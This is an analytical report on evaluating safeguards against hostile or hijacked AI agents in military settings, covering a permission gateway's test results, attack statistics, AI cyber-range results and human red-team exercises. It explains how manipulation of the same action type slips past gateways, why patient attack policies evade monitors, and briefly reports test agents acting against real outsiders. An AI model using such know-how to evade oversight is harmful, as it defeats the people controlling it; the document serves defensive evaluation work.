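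To measure the gateway's effect on legitimate work, Muruaga used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed about 84 percent of its jobs without the gateway. When the gateway refused every action that needed human approval, the success rate fell by 13.9 percentage points, a loss of about one in six of the jobs the agent would otherwise have completed. The drop ranged from 4.0 points for travel jobs to 18.8 for banking. When the software simulated a person who gave approval, the success rate fell by 8.6 points, a loss of about one in ten. The 8.6-point figure probably understates the loss a little, since real approvers take time and sometimes refuse legitimate requests.

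Published AI control evaluations generally let the red team develop a whole attack policy and adapt it to the safeguards, rather than just insert one known action.

### Why the gateway stopped theft more fully than manipulation

To steal data, an agent usually has to take two different types of action, reading something confidential and then sending it somewhere. The gateway can block the sending because the reading has already happened, without inferring the agent's intent. The legitimate jobs seldom require both, so a general ban on sending after a confidential read disrupts relatively little of that work.

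Manipulation may take only one step, of the same type as the job itself. The gateway sorts actions into broad types such as reading, writing and deleting. An agent that manages a calendar has to be allowed to write entries, and writing a false entry is the same type of action as writing a useful one. This overlap accounts for all 14 cases of manipulation that got through, 12 in office work and 2 in banking. In the travel jobs, where the attacks did not overlap with the declared task, the gateway stopped every attempt at manipulation. The four cases of destruction that got through were due to a gap in the list of forbidden combinations.

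Muruaga considers neither cause a core limitation of the design. This is reasonable for the gap in the list, which an administrator can fill, but less convincing for the overlap. Narrower categories help only up to a point, because two orders of the same type can differ only in the unit or time they specify, and the design leaves checks on such details to other software. In InjecAgent, the gateway let through 60.4 percent of the 510 attacks that do their harm in a single action, but stopped all 544 attempts at data theft.

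Even the perfect score against theft depended on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one entry from the list, the success rate of data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0 to 39.9 percent. An organisation that used the same software with a slightly worse list could see many more thefts succeed.

For a command network, the figures for manipulation and single-action harm deserve more weight than the figure for theft. The force-allocation agent's job is to propose moves, and its proposals to move the screening unit and the maintenance unit were of the same type. Neither a ban on combinations nor a comparison with the declared task would catch the harmful proposal.

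### What a result of zero means

If a red team tries an attack policy 300 times in a sandbox and never succeeds, the 95 percent upper bound on the policy's probability of success is about 1 percent. If the true probability is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.01 and smaller for any larger p. For any large number of trials n without a success, the bound is roughly 3/n. The 392 combinations in which the gateway stopped every attack would give a bound of about 0.8 percent.

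However, the formula requires independent trials, and these were not independent. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 jobs, so Muruaga's 609 combinations used each job about six times on average, and they also reused attacks. The gateway follows fixed rules, so it will normally give the same answer to the same types of action. In an extreme case, 300 trials might consist of 10 attacks, each tried on 30 jobs, with every attack either always working or never working. The testers would then have only 10 independent observations. If all 10 attacks failed, the upper bound on the share of such attacks that would work would be 26 percent.

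The bound also applies only to the attack policy that the red team tried. The testers could run that policy another 3,000 times and lower their upper bound to about 0.1 percent without discovering that a different policy would succeed 30 percent of the time.

A red team with time for only 300 trials has to choose between testing many policies and measuring a few precisely. It could try 30 policies 10 times each, but if a policy failed all 10 trials, the upper bound on its success rate would still be 26 percent. A reasonable compromise is to try many policies briefly and then test the most promising one at length. The longer test should use fresh jobs, because the policy that does best in a brief trial probably owes some of its score to luck.

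Muruaga describes the published figures as observed success rates, not worst-case bounds. The test inserted a known action at one fixed point in each run. It did not include an attacker who mixes harmful actions with legitimate ones over many steps, or one who learns from the gateway's refusals. In the earlier notation, the test measured H(b) for one simple behaviour b and did not look for the maximum of H.

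Zero successes also make it hard to compare safeguards. Muruaga ran Progent, a rival system for controlling an agent's permissions, on the same benchmark with the same model. Both systems kept the success rate of theft and every other measured attack at 0 percent in the domains available for comparison. One may be much stronger than the other, but finding out would take a harder attack.

### Repeated attempts and capture

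An agent in a headquarters may get many chances to do harm. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. A safeguard with a high score per attempt can therefore fail quite often over a deployment.

Attempts are not always independent. A gateway with fixed rules will refuse the same action every time, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating it. But a monitor based on a language model, or an officer whose alertness varies, may allow an action after refusing it earlier.

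The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how repetition affects hijacking attacks. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which first appeared in January 2025, attacks with five different goals succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. When the testers made 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80 percent. It would have been almost exactly 100 percent if every attempt had had an independent 57 percent chance, so the attacks must have differed a lot in difficulty, with some succeeding nearly every time and others hardly ever. Evaluators should therefore calculate the effect of repetition separately for each goal. CAISI also recommends this because an average gives one goal, sending a harmless email, the same weight as another, stealing files and demanding a ransom.

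So far the attacker has been able to fail without consequences. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that the defenders catch the attacker with probability d, and that capture ends the deployment. An attempt cannot have both outcomes, and with probability 1 − p − d it has neither and the attacker tries again. The probability of success before capture is then

p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p/(p + d)

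With p = 0.01 and d = 0.2, this comes to 0.01/0.21, or about 5 percent, even if the attacker has unlimited time. Most attackers would be caught within the first few attempts. The monitor in this example greatly reduces the danger even though it misses four out of five attempts.

The formula also shows that the attack policy with the highest success rate per attempt isn't always the most dangerous. The table compares three hypothetical policies.

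| Attack policy | Success per attempt (p) | Capture per attempt (d) | Success before capture within 50 attempts | Success before capture with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.05 | 0.5 | 9% | 9% |
| Moderate | 0.01 | 0.2 | 5% | 5% |
| Patient | 0.001 | 0.005 | 4% | 17% |

The patient policy is the least dangerous over 50 attempts and the most dangerous over a long deployment. A red team that ranked policies by p alone would choose the aggressive one and underestimate the long-term risk by nearly half. To find the worst case, testers have to measure both p and d and know roughly how many attempts the agent will have. Muruaga's test ended each run after one inserted attack, so it estimates p but not d.

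The formula also holds only if capture ends the deployment. Suppose 12 headquarters each use a copy of the same hostile agent, and staff at each one treat an alert as a local fault and switch off only their own copy. With p = 0.01 and d = 0.2, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is 44 percent instead of 5 percent. Switching off every copy after the first alert would restore most of the protection, but it would also leave all 12 headquarters without a tool they may depend on.

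False alarms make staff reluctant to take such a step. If a monitor flags 1 percent of an honest agent's actions and every alert ends the deployment, the agent will last about 100 actions on average. Staff would probably investigate alerts before acting, or start to ignore them. In the formula, d is the chance that someone stops the agent, which may be much lower than the chance that the monitor raises an alert.

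### How a weak red team makes safeguards look strong

A low attack success rate can result from good safeguards or from a poor attack, and testers cannot tell which from the rate alone. In CAISI's experiments, the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time against an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using one set of jobs, and tested them on jobs they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

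The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, for which the red team had not designed them. This model is now old, and the experiment tested its own resistance to hijacking rather than safeguards outside it. But there is no obvious reason external safeguards would avoid the same problem. *AgentDojo* had described its attacks as relatively simple and expected others to add better ones.

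CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a much larger effort, a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. According to Muruaga, the success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. At a rate of 0.5 percent, there is a 22 percent chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail.

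In the contest, attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true. A red team that practises only on a weak system may therefore learn little that helps it against a strong one.

An untrusted agent may be hostile from the start and need no hijacking, so the relevant figure is the 12.1 percent of manipulative actions that the gateway lets through, or more if a better attack exists. For a loyal agent under attack from outside, that figure can be multiplied by the 8.5 percent of attempts in which attackers hijack the model. The result, about 1 percent, might be a fair rough estimate if the two probabilities are independent.

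Defenders of control evaluations reasonably reply that testers can compensate for a weak red team by giving it extra help. They can show the red team the safeguards' exact rules, let it practise on a copy and give it as many resets as it wants. A real hostile agent would usually have to work out the rules for itself, and each mistake might expose it. If the safeguards hold against a red team with this help, they will probably also hold against a somewhat more skilful attacker without it.

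Muruaga did this on a small scale, designing 23 attacks, in 43 variants, with full knowledge of the gateway. Of the 24 variants that aimed at a forbidden outcome, the gateway blocked all but one, which spread its actions over more than one session. A weakness is that the same person designed the gateway and the attacks. Someone who overlooked a flaw when building a safeguard is likely to overlook it again when attacking it, and Muruaga lists the lack of an outside red team among the study's limitations.

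It is also unclear how much skill a given amount of help can replace. Full knowledge of the rules makes it easier for the red team to carry out an attack it has thought of, but doesn't necessarily help it think of one. Too much help, such as a commander's password, may let the red team do damage that no agent in the real network could do, and the buyer may then reject safeguards that were good enough. The help should therefore consist mainly of knowledge and practice, and the red team should have the same permissions as the agent.

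### What a simulated network leaves out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks and instructs models to attack them. These cyber ranges measure a model's skill as an attacker, so they are not strictly control evaluations. But the defences face a similar problem, because the attacker already has access to the network. The ranges are also more elaborate than a set of office tasks.

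An early range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm, so d in the capture formula was zero. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

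AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes it as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find. The goal is to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. In results published on 1 December, two OpenAI models did this in every run they completed, with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve out of 12 gives a 95 percent lower bound of about 78 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate in Zero Energy.

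The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the network would have looked secure if AISI had used only Sol as its attacker. Expert judgment would not have corrected that impression, because AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Testers should therefore report the date and the attacking model with each result, and repeat the test when a stronger model appears.

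Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main things that Zero Energy left out. Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team watched the network, and neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents. The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most companies rely on to check identities. AISI also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation.

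The lack of a security team affects the meaning of the score most, because attackers that pose very different risks can get the same score on a range without defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per run and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, but both scored 100 percent because nobody was trying to stop them. Suppose a security team had a 10 percent chance of detecting and stopping the attack in each hour. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would then have about a 20 percent chance of finishing, and one lasting 42.6 hours about a 1 percent chance. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have a 57 percent chance. These figures are illustrative, and an attacker that expected a security team might behave differently.

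Some of the omissions make the attack easier, but others make it harder. Real users make mistakes that an attacker can exploit, and real companies often have old systems that nobody has updated. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped to review the range, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. The success rate in Zero Energy is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate in a real company. An evaluator would have to estimate the effect of each omission separately.

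According to AISI's explanation, which Mathur quotes, a misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers had intended, although the models had no login credentials. This weakens the evidence that the models could break in from outside. The error matters less for judging what an untrusted agent could do, since such an agent would start inside anyway. AISI plans to fix the error and test both starting positions. Because a sandbox can differ from its design, testers need to check its actual connections before they interpret a score.

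Making a sandbox more realistic can make it less safe. In an earlier AISI test, agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs they used it to act against real people outside the exercise. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added monitoring during tests. AISI kept the internet off for all the Zero Energy runs. This protected outsiders, but AISI could not observe what the models would have done with online information and tools.

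## Red-team tests on live military networks and guarded nuclear sites

Working military networks have the real users, security staff and old equipment that AISI's simulated companies lacked. For more than twenty years, the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has sent human red teams into these networks to test whether they could disrupt a military mission. These tests are probably the closest public evidence on how much harm an attacker can do from inside a command network while its defenders are at work. They are not control evaluations, however, because the red teams do not stand in for an AI agent.

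DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* describes the programme as it stood in fiscal 2023, which ended that September. Congress directed DOT&E to start the programme in fiscal 2003 and to hold the tests during major exercises. Many of the tests take place at combatant commands, the US headquarters that direct forces from several services in one region, such as the Pacific, or for one function, such as transport.

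### How a computer intrusion becomes a military loss

In a major exercise, a command's staff fights a simulated war, often on the networks it uses for real work. The test office pays for red teams to play the enemy's hackers and uses intelligence about real adversaries to make the attacks realistic. Separate teams then assess what happened to individual systems, the network and the operation as a whole.

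A red team cannot damage a logistics system that real units depend on, so it shows only that it could have. A leader of the opposing force helps estimate how the damage would have affected the mission and tells the exercise controllers, who write the effects into the scenario. Suppose the red team gains access that would let it change a database of fuel deliveries. It leaves the records alone, but the leader estimates that false entries would have delayed fuel for two battalions by a day. The controllers tell the staff that both battalions have stopped, and the commander has to manage without them.

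A control evaluation could use the same method, since testers cannot reset a real unit that has gone the wrong way. If a harmful order got through, the controllers would stop it before it reached the unit and continue the scenario as if the unit had moved. The testers could then count how many battalions such orders would have put out of position.

This method's weakness is that it relies on the judgment of the people who do the translating. If there was an even chance that somebody would have noticed the false fuel records, controllers who announce the delay as a fact will overstate the harm. They may also understate it, because an imaginary error does not spread to the other systems that read the same database. Testers should therefore report what the red team demonstrated separately from the loss they inferred.

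Testers can sometimes reproduce the effects of an attack directly. In fiscal 2023, the test office developed tools for use on aircraft flying in exercises. The tools safely imitate the effects of attacks on combat identification transponders, which are used to distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Crews can then discover the problem themselves, which tests whether they notice it and how they respond.

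Exercise planners also limit what a red team may do. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 reported that, a decade after the military's leadership ordered realistic cyber conditions in major exercises, planners still seldom permitted effects that would put leaders, operators and network defenders under real strain. Two years later, DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) found that exercise authorities usually decided that an unrestricted red team would interfere with too many other training goals. This is understandable when a large staff has gathered to practise something else. But because of these limits, the worst harm recorded in such an exercise may be less than the safeguards would have allowed.

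### What happened once attackers were inside

In fiscal 2023, the programme assessed nine combatant commands and four services. Perimeter defences, which keep outsiders out of a network, were effective at most of them. Defences against attackers already inside were often lacking, and DOT&E reported that red teams inside the perimeter generally succeeded, which harmed the mission. This result is now old but still a useful baseline.

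The programme covered ten commands and four services in fiscal 2024. Red teams found it harder than in previous years to gain and keep access to many networks, and some defenders had new tools that better detected malicious activity. However, DOT&E repeated its finding about attackers inside the perimeter word for word, which makes it hard to tell how much had changed.

A stronger perimeter does not make an untrusted agent less dangerous, because the agent starts inside. The test office does not publish success rates, but if a hypothetical perimeter stopped 80 percent of attackers and 90 percent of those who got in achieved their aim, an outsider would succeed 18 percent of the time. Strengthening the perimeter to stop 90 percent of attackers would reduce that to 9 percent, but a hostile agent would still succeed 90 percent of the time.

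Red teams generally succeed once inside a network, but this finding may make internal defences look worse than they are. Suppose five of ten networks have strong defences throughout and the other five have weak ones. A red team that has to break in will get into only the five weak networks, succeed in all of them, and report that it always succeeds once inside. If it had started inside all ten, it would have succeeded in only half.

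According to DOT&E, at least two commands had strengthened their headquarters networks so much in fiscal 2022 that red teams could not penetrate them or move around inside, even when testers gave the teams access. This suggests that a network can be made difficult to exploit from the inside, although the public account leaves out how much access the red teams received.

In its fiscal 2024 recommendations, DOT&E advised the Pentagon to assume that attackers had already breached its networks, and to routinely give red teams immediate access so that they don't use up scarce resources breaking in. This would bring the tests closer to a control evaluation and let testers compare the internal defences of all networks, including those with strong perimeters.

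The exercises also revealed weaknesses that a diagram of the safeguards might not show. DOT&E found that some lower-level organisations relied completely on protections run at higher levels and did not know when those protections had failed. An evaluator who assumed that each headquarters had its own independent safeguard would miss that one failure could expose several at once. In fiscal 2024, many defenders did not receive important alerts because they lacked the training to adjust their new tools, so a monitor's detection rate in a laboratory would have been a poor guide to its performance on their networks.

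DOT&E reported for fiscal 2023 that commands almost always did better when the programme reassessed them. The programme gives each command recommendations that should help it improve. But some of the improvement may be specific to the red team's methods, so a different attacker might find less change.

### Campaigns that last for months

Red teams normally get one or two weeks on the network during an exercise or test, but much longer in what the programme calls persistent cyber operations. One such campaign in fiscal 2023 lasted about six months and involved three red teams working on numerous headquarters and subordinate networks in several theatres. It supported exercises at the Indo-Pacific and Transportation Commands.

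The extra time allows red teams to look around quietly, acquire wider privileges and choose when to cause an effect. They then give the exercise's red team their access, so it can start from an established position. A hostile agent that had worked in a headquarters for months before a crisis could be in a similar position.

Red teams testing a live network must report critical findings immediately under US Cyber Command's guidance, since a real enemy might exploit the same weakness. If the defenders fix it before the exercise starts, the exercise red team loses an advantage that a real attacker would have kept. Testers in a sandbox avoid this problem because they can leave a weakness in place without endangering anyone.

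DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes how red teams in these campaigns used access gained from commands around the world to prepare and direct activity in other commands' areas of responsibility. This suggests that an organisation chart does not reliably show how far an attacker can reach. The report does not state how many commands one point of access opened up, so evaluators cannot get a figure for effective reach from it. Access to a computer also does not necessarily let an attacker task the units that depend on it.

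### Attackers with valid credentials

The Pentagon's main defense against attackers inside its networks is a set of practices called Zero Trust, which requires users and software to present suitable credentials for every action, even when they are already inside the network. DOT&E expected full implementation to take several years and thought it would probably need more training, expertise and automation than the Pentagon had planned.

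In fiscal 2024, the programme ran limited tests of classified networks with Zero Trust features. In one, the protections failed because the network was poorly maintained. In another, software problems stopped the data protection from working at all. These are only two cases involving early versions, but they show why evaluators should test safeguards as installed rather than as designed.

Even if it worked perfectly, Zero Trust would only partly solve the problem of an untrusted agent. If permissions were narrow, it could keep what the agent can reach directly close to what it is authorised to reach. But in fiscal 2022, DOT&E found that limiting users to the access they need was still difficult across the department. Like Muruaga's gateway, Zero Trust would also let through a harmful proposal of a type the agent is allowed to make.

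### Shortages of testers, access and information

A weak red team can make a military network look secure, just as it can in a sandbox. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2023 that the Pentagon's red teams had too few people and resources, had lost many experienced members over several years, and would probably take many years to recover. Demand for the programme's specialist team, which does its most advanced work, almost doubled in fiscal 2024. Automation has helped a little. A new tool that records and maps red-team members' actions cut the work of mapping by an estimated 50 percent.

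The shortage later extended to DOT&E, which oversees the tests. In August 2025, the office had too few staff to observe a military test organisation's cyber assessment of a version of the Pentagon's Microsoft-based office software. It planned to study how recent cuts to the department's test workforce had affected the department's expertise in important fields, and called for more trained cyber testers.

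Most red teams also cannot fully understand or imitate the most advanced adversaries, because the intelligence on what those adversaries can do is so highly classified. This might be less of a problem in a control evaluation of an AI agent, since the testers could obtain the same model the real agent uses and have it help develop attacks.

Some parts of the network are closed to testers. The Pentagon has moved critical missions and classified data to commercial clouds. In fiscal 2023, testers could not independently test the cloud companies' infrastructure because their access was limited, although the Pentagon's main cloud contracts required such tests. A year later, DOT&E reported that the Pentagon was storing more critical data in these clouds without having run its own realistic tests, which the defence law for 2023 required. If an AI agent and its permission system ran in such a cloud,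 military testers could check the agent's orders but might not be able to check the infrastructure meant to restrict them.

The exercises also seldom fully test commands' backup arrangements, such as alternative means of communication. This gap would matter for an AI agent because one safeguard is revoking its access, and a headquarters that has never practised working without the agent may hesitate to switch it off, even after a clear warning.

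The programme writes up each assessment in a classified report, which further limits what outsiders can learn. The public knows that red teams were "generally successful" but not how many attempts they made, what access they started with or how much damage would have followed. The programme has several hundred assessments on file and is experimenting with language models to find trends in them. Officials with access to the classified reports might be able to estimate roughly how often safeguards fail against human attackers, and an evaluator could then adjust those estimates for an AI agent.

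### A virtual copy of nuclear command systems

Some command systems are too important to attack even in an exercise. The United States commands and communicates with its nuclear forces through a mixture of old and new equipment that cannot support operations and testing at the same time. Ongoing modernisation makes testing even harder.

To get around this, the test office sponsored a detailed virtual copy of some of the older systems. Red teams could attack the copy without interfering with the real systems, and defenders could use it to test new protections and decide where to place sensors. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E and its partners were still developing the copy and had not yet validated that it behaves sufficiently like the original.

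Validating a copy of one of these systems is particularly hard because testers need to know how the real system behaves under attack, and they cannot safely observe that. They can check that the copy and the original respond in the same way to normal messages. They might also compare how the two respond to harmless errors or past faults. But the two could match in all of these cases and still respond differently to a deliberate attack.

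The copy also includes only some of the older systems. If an attacker could reach a nuclear command system through a newer system outside the copy, no test on the copy would reveal that route. The copy is therefore better for finding weaknesses, which testers can then look for in the real equipment, than for ruling them out.

The programme has continued to observe the real systems during exercises. In US Strategic Command's Global Thunder 2025 exercise, it saw measurable improvements in how the command combined sensor data from several nuclear command networks to make mission decisions. Better monitoring ought to help against a hostile agent too, but DOT&E does not present the exercise as a test against an insider.

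### How much of the testing concerned AI

AI systems have so far been a small part of the programme's work. The table is based on the programme's published lists of activities. The totals are not strictly comparable, because the list for 2023 did not count long campaigns separately.

| Activity | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments of mission effects during exercises | 15 | 15 | 16 |
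| Assessments of network security, cooperative tests and tabletop exercises | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| Long campaigns | Not counted separately | 8 | 6 |
| Assessments of physical security | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Special assessments of AI and machine learning | None listed | 2 | 1 |
| All listed activities | 50 | 78 | 72 |

In fiscal 2023, the programme was preparing to test AI. It held the first of a series of tabletop exercises on one technology, arranged a permanent test range, and worked with the Pentagon's AI office to obtain models for red teams to practise on. A year later, it still described its AI work as preparation. The department also issued its first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which DOT&E called a starting point for developing best practices.

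Only one AI assessment is listed for fiscal 2025, but testers may also have examined AI as part of larger systems. The office also completed a report for the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. But it said that cyber test teams needed more expertise in AI-based attacks and defences, and that measuring the risks of AI-enabled systems would require more people who could integrate software and analyse data.

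Much of this preparation concerns attacks on AI systems. A control evaluation would also require red teams to act through an AI system, using its permissions against the force that deployed it. Existing red teams have many of the necessary skills, but they would need different rules and a way to replace the agent's output.

The Joint Fires Network, which is meant to help US forces in the Pacific coordinate strikes, might be a suitable place to try this. In fiscal 2024, the programme studied the network's design, carried out a first red-team assessment and observed the network in a major exercise. It listed six more assessments in fiscal 2025. The public reports do not include the detailed findings, but the programme has already done some of the groundwork for a test that starts inside a network used for tasking.

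Results for other military systems give only a rough idea of whether defences are improving. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E assessed the survivability of 12 systems and judged 6 survivable, compared with 40 of 132, or 30 percent, over the previous nine years. Vulnerability to cyberattack was the main reason for the 2025 failures. Because the 2025 rate of 50 percent is based on only 12 systems, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 79 percent. The mix of systems also changes from year to year.

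### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies in advance what kind of attacker a guarded site must withstand. At least once every three years, each nuclear power plant faces a force-on-force inspection, in which a trained mock force tries to reach and destroy enough equipment to cause a serious accident. Both sides use simulated weapons, controllers keep the exercise safe, and a separate group of guards continues to protect the real plant.

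The NRC calls the specified attacker the design basis threat. Its public regulations describe a well-trained group whose members are willing to kill or be killed, may attack from several directions, and have help from an insider. The insider may only supply information, or may actively help by letting the attackers in or disabling alarms. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and other details secret.

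Declaring the threat makes the result easier to interpret. Guards who win have shown that they can defeat that kind of force under those conditions. If a Pentagon red team fails to get through, an outsider cannot tell whether the defenders were good or the red team was short of people and time. Still, one exercise is very little evidence. Even winning three independent exercises out of three would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a 63 percent chance of losing the next one.

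A military buyer could specify a threat for AI agents in the same way. For example, it could require the safeguards to withstand 1,000 attempts by an attacker that is based on the most capable model available and has the real agent's permissions and full knowledge of the safeguards. The testers would first have to show that their red team met this standard, and the buyer would have to revise the standard as models improved.

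The specified threat has to match the enemy that the force expects to face. NRC rules leave defense against enemy states to the government rather than to a plant's operator, but a military command has to include enemy states in its specification. If a buyer chose a weaker attacker because the safeguards could defeat it, the test would not show whether they could stop the expected enemy.

Force-on-force inspections also differ from control evaluations in the insider's role. In an inspection, the insider helps an armed group that the guards will recognise as hostile on sight. An untrusted agent might have no outside accomplice and do nothing that looks like an attack. Plants deal with insiders who act alone mainly through background checks, observation of staff behaviour and access restrictions, and a mock armed assault tests these measures only in part.

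### How an AI agent differs from a human intruder

Both practices show that testers can assume an attacker has inside help and still avoid causing real harm. It is harder to predict from their results how well the same defences would work against an AI agent.

A monitor that is good enough against human intruders could be much too slow against an AI agent, even if it raises the alert equally early. If security staff need 20 minutes to investigate an alert and cut off the attacker, a human who acts every 10 minutes will take two more actions in that time, while an agent that acts every two seconds will take 600. Limiting how many orders the agent may issue per hour would remove much of this advantage, but a commander may want the agent because it is fast.

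Human red teams often have to acquire wider privileges and move from one system to another, and defenders can detect both activities. An agent that already holds valid permissions can skip these steps if it does its damage through its assigned tools. Detection rates from the exercises may therefore overstate how often defenders would catch such an agent.

In other respects, the exercises may overstate the danger from AI agents. A human expert inside a network can bring specialised tools, while an agent may be limited to a few functions that a gateway checks. An agent that can only recommend unit moves could be unable to do much of what a red team did inside the network.

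The exercises are least informative about an agent's influence as an adviser. Staff will try to remove a red team if they notice it breaking into a logistics database, but they want the force-allocation agent in their headquarters. They read its proposals all day and may have found them useful for months. To measure the agent's effective reach, testers would have to mix harmful proposals in with the ordinary ones and count how many the staff approve.

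## Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations

Experimenters have given people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and recorded how often they accept it. The results matter because human approval is often the last safeguard before an agent's proposal becomes an order. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that such software has escaped scrutiny because of a flawed assumption that it preserves human judgment.

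Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies, for example by accepting the advice when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reasons to follow it. Automation bias lets a hostile agent do more through the people who approve its recommendations. Algorithm aversion limits what the agent can do this way, but also makes an honest agent less useful.

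### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After answering, they usually received a second opinion attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst on their team. This opinion was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

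Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. People moderately familiar with AI were the most likely to switch, with a 29 percent chance, compared with 19 percent for the least familiar and 22 percent for the most familiar. These figures include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure how often people accepted bad advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the earlier survey in 2022. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had a predicted 8.3 percent chance of switching to it (95 percent confidence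 interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent), compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The paper also gives lower rates, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which include rounds in which the advice was right.

If the officer in the 12-battalion example passed 8.3 percent of harmful recommendations instead of 20 percent, the agent's expected reach would fall from 5.6 battalions to 4.7. But the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent is probably too low to use here. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which wrong advice matched a wrong first answer and the cadet had no reason to switch. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, which is close to guessing. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, cadets who started with a correct answer and got wrong advice switched roughly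 11 percent of the time, and members of the public roughly 35 percent.

The cadets also had two advantages that an officer in a headquarters may lack. They gave an answer before they saw the advice, and they could see the aircraft. An officer usually reads an agent's proposal before forming a view, and may depend on the same agent for the facts.

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, but in only 4.6 percent when its testing was described as unfinished. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is fair if the description is accurate. But an agent that behaved well in testing and would turn hostile later would arrive at a headquarters with the same description.

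### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

The largest of the military experiments found aversion to AI advice. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. He found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

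This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But it doesn't give evaluators the failure rate they need, which is the share of harmful recommendations that participants would have approved, because it only compares responses to human and AI advice. If participants had approved 70 percent of strikes recommended by a human and 60 percent of those recommended by the AI, they would have been averse to the AI and still have approved most of its targets.

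The aversion was also strongest where the stakes were obvious. Soldiers who are wary of a proposal to kill people near a school may not be wary of the force-allocation agent's proposal to move a screening unit, which looked like routine administration.

More detailed information removed the gap between human and AI advice. The researchers consider this an improvement because it led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. It probably is an improvement when the agent is honest. But a hostile agent would write its own explanations, so a control evaluation should let the red team write them too.

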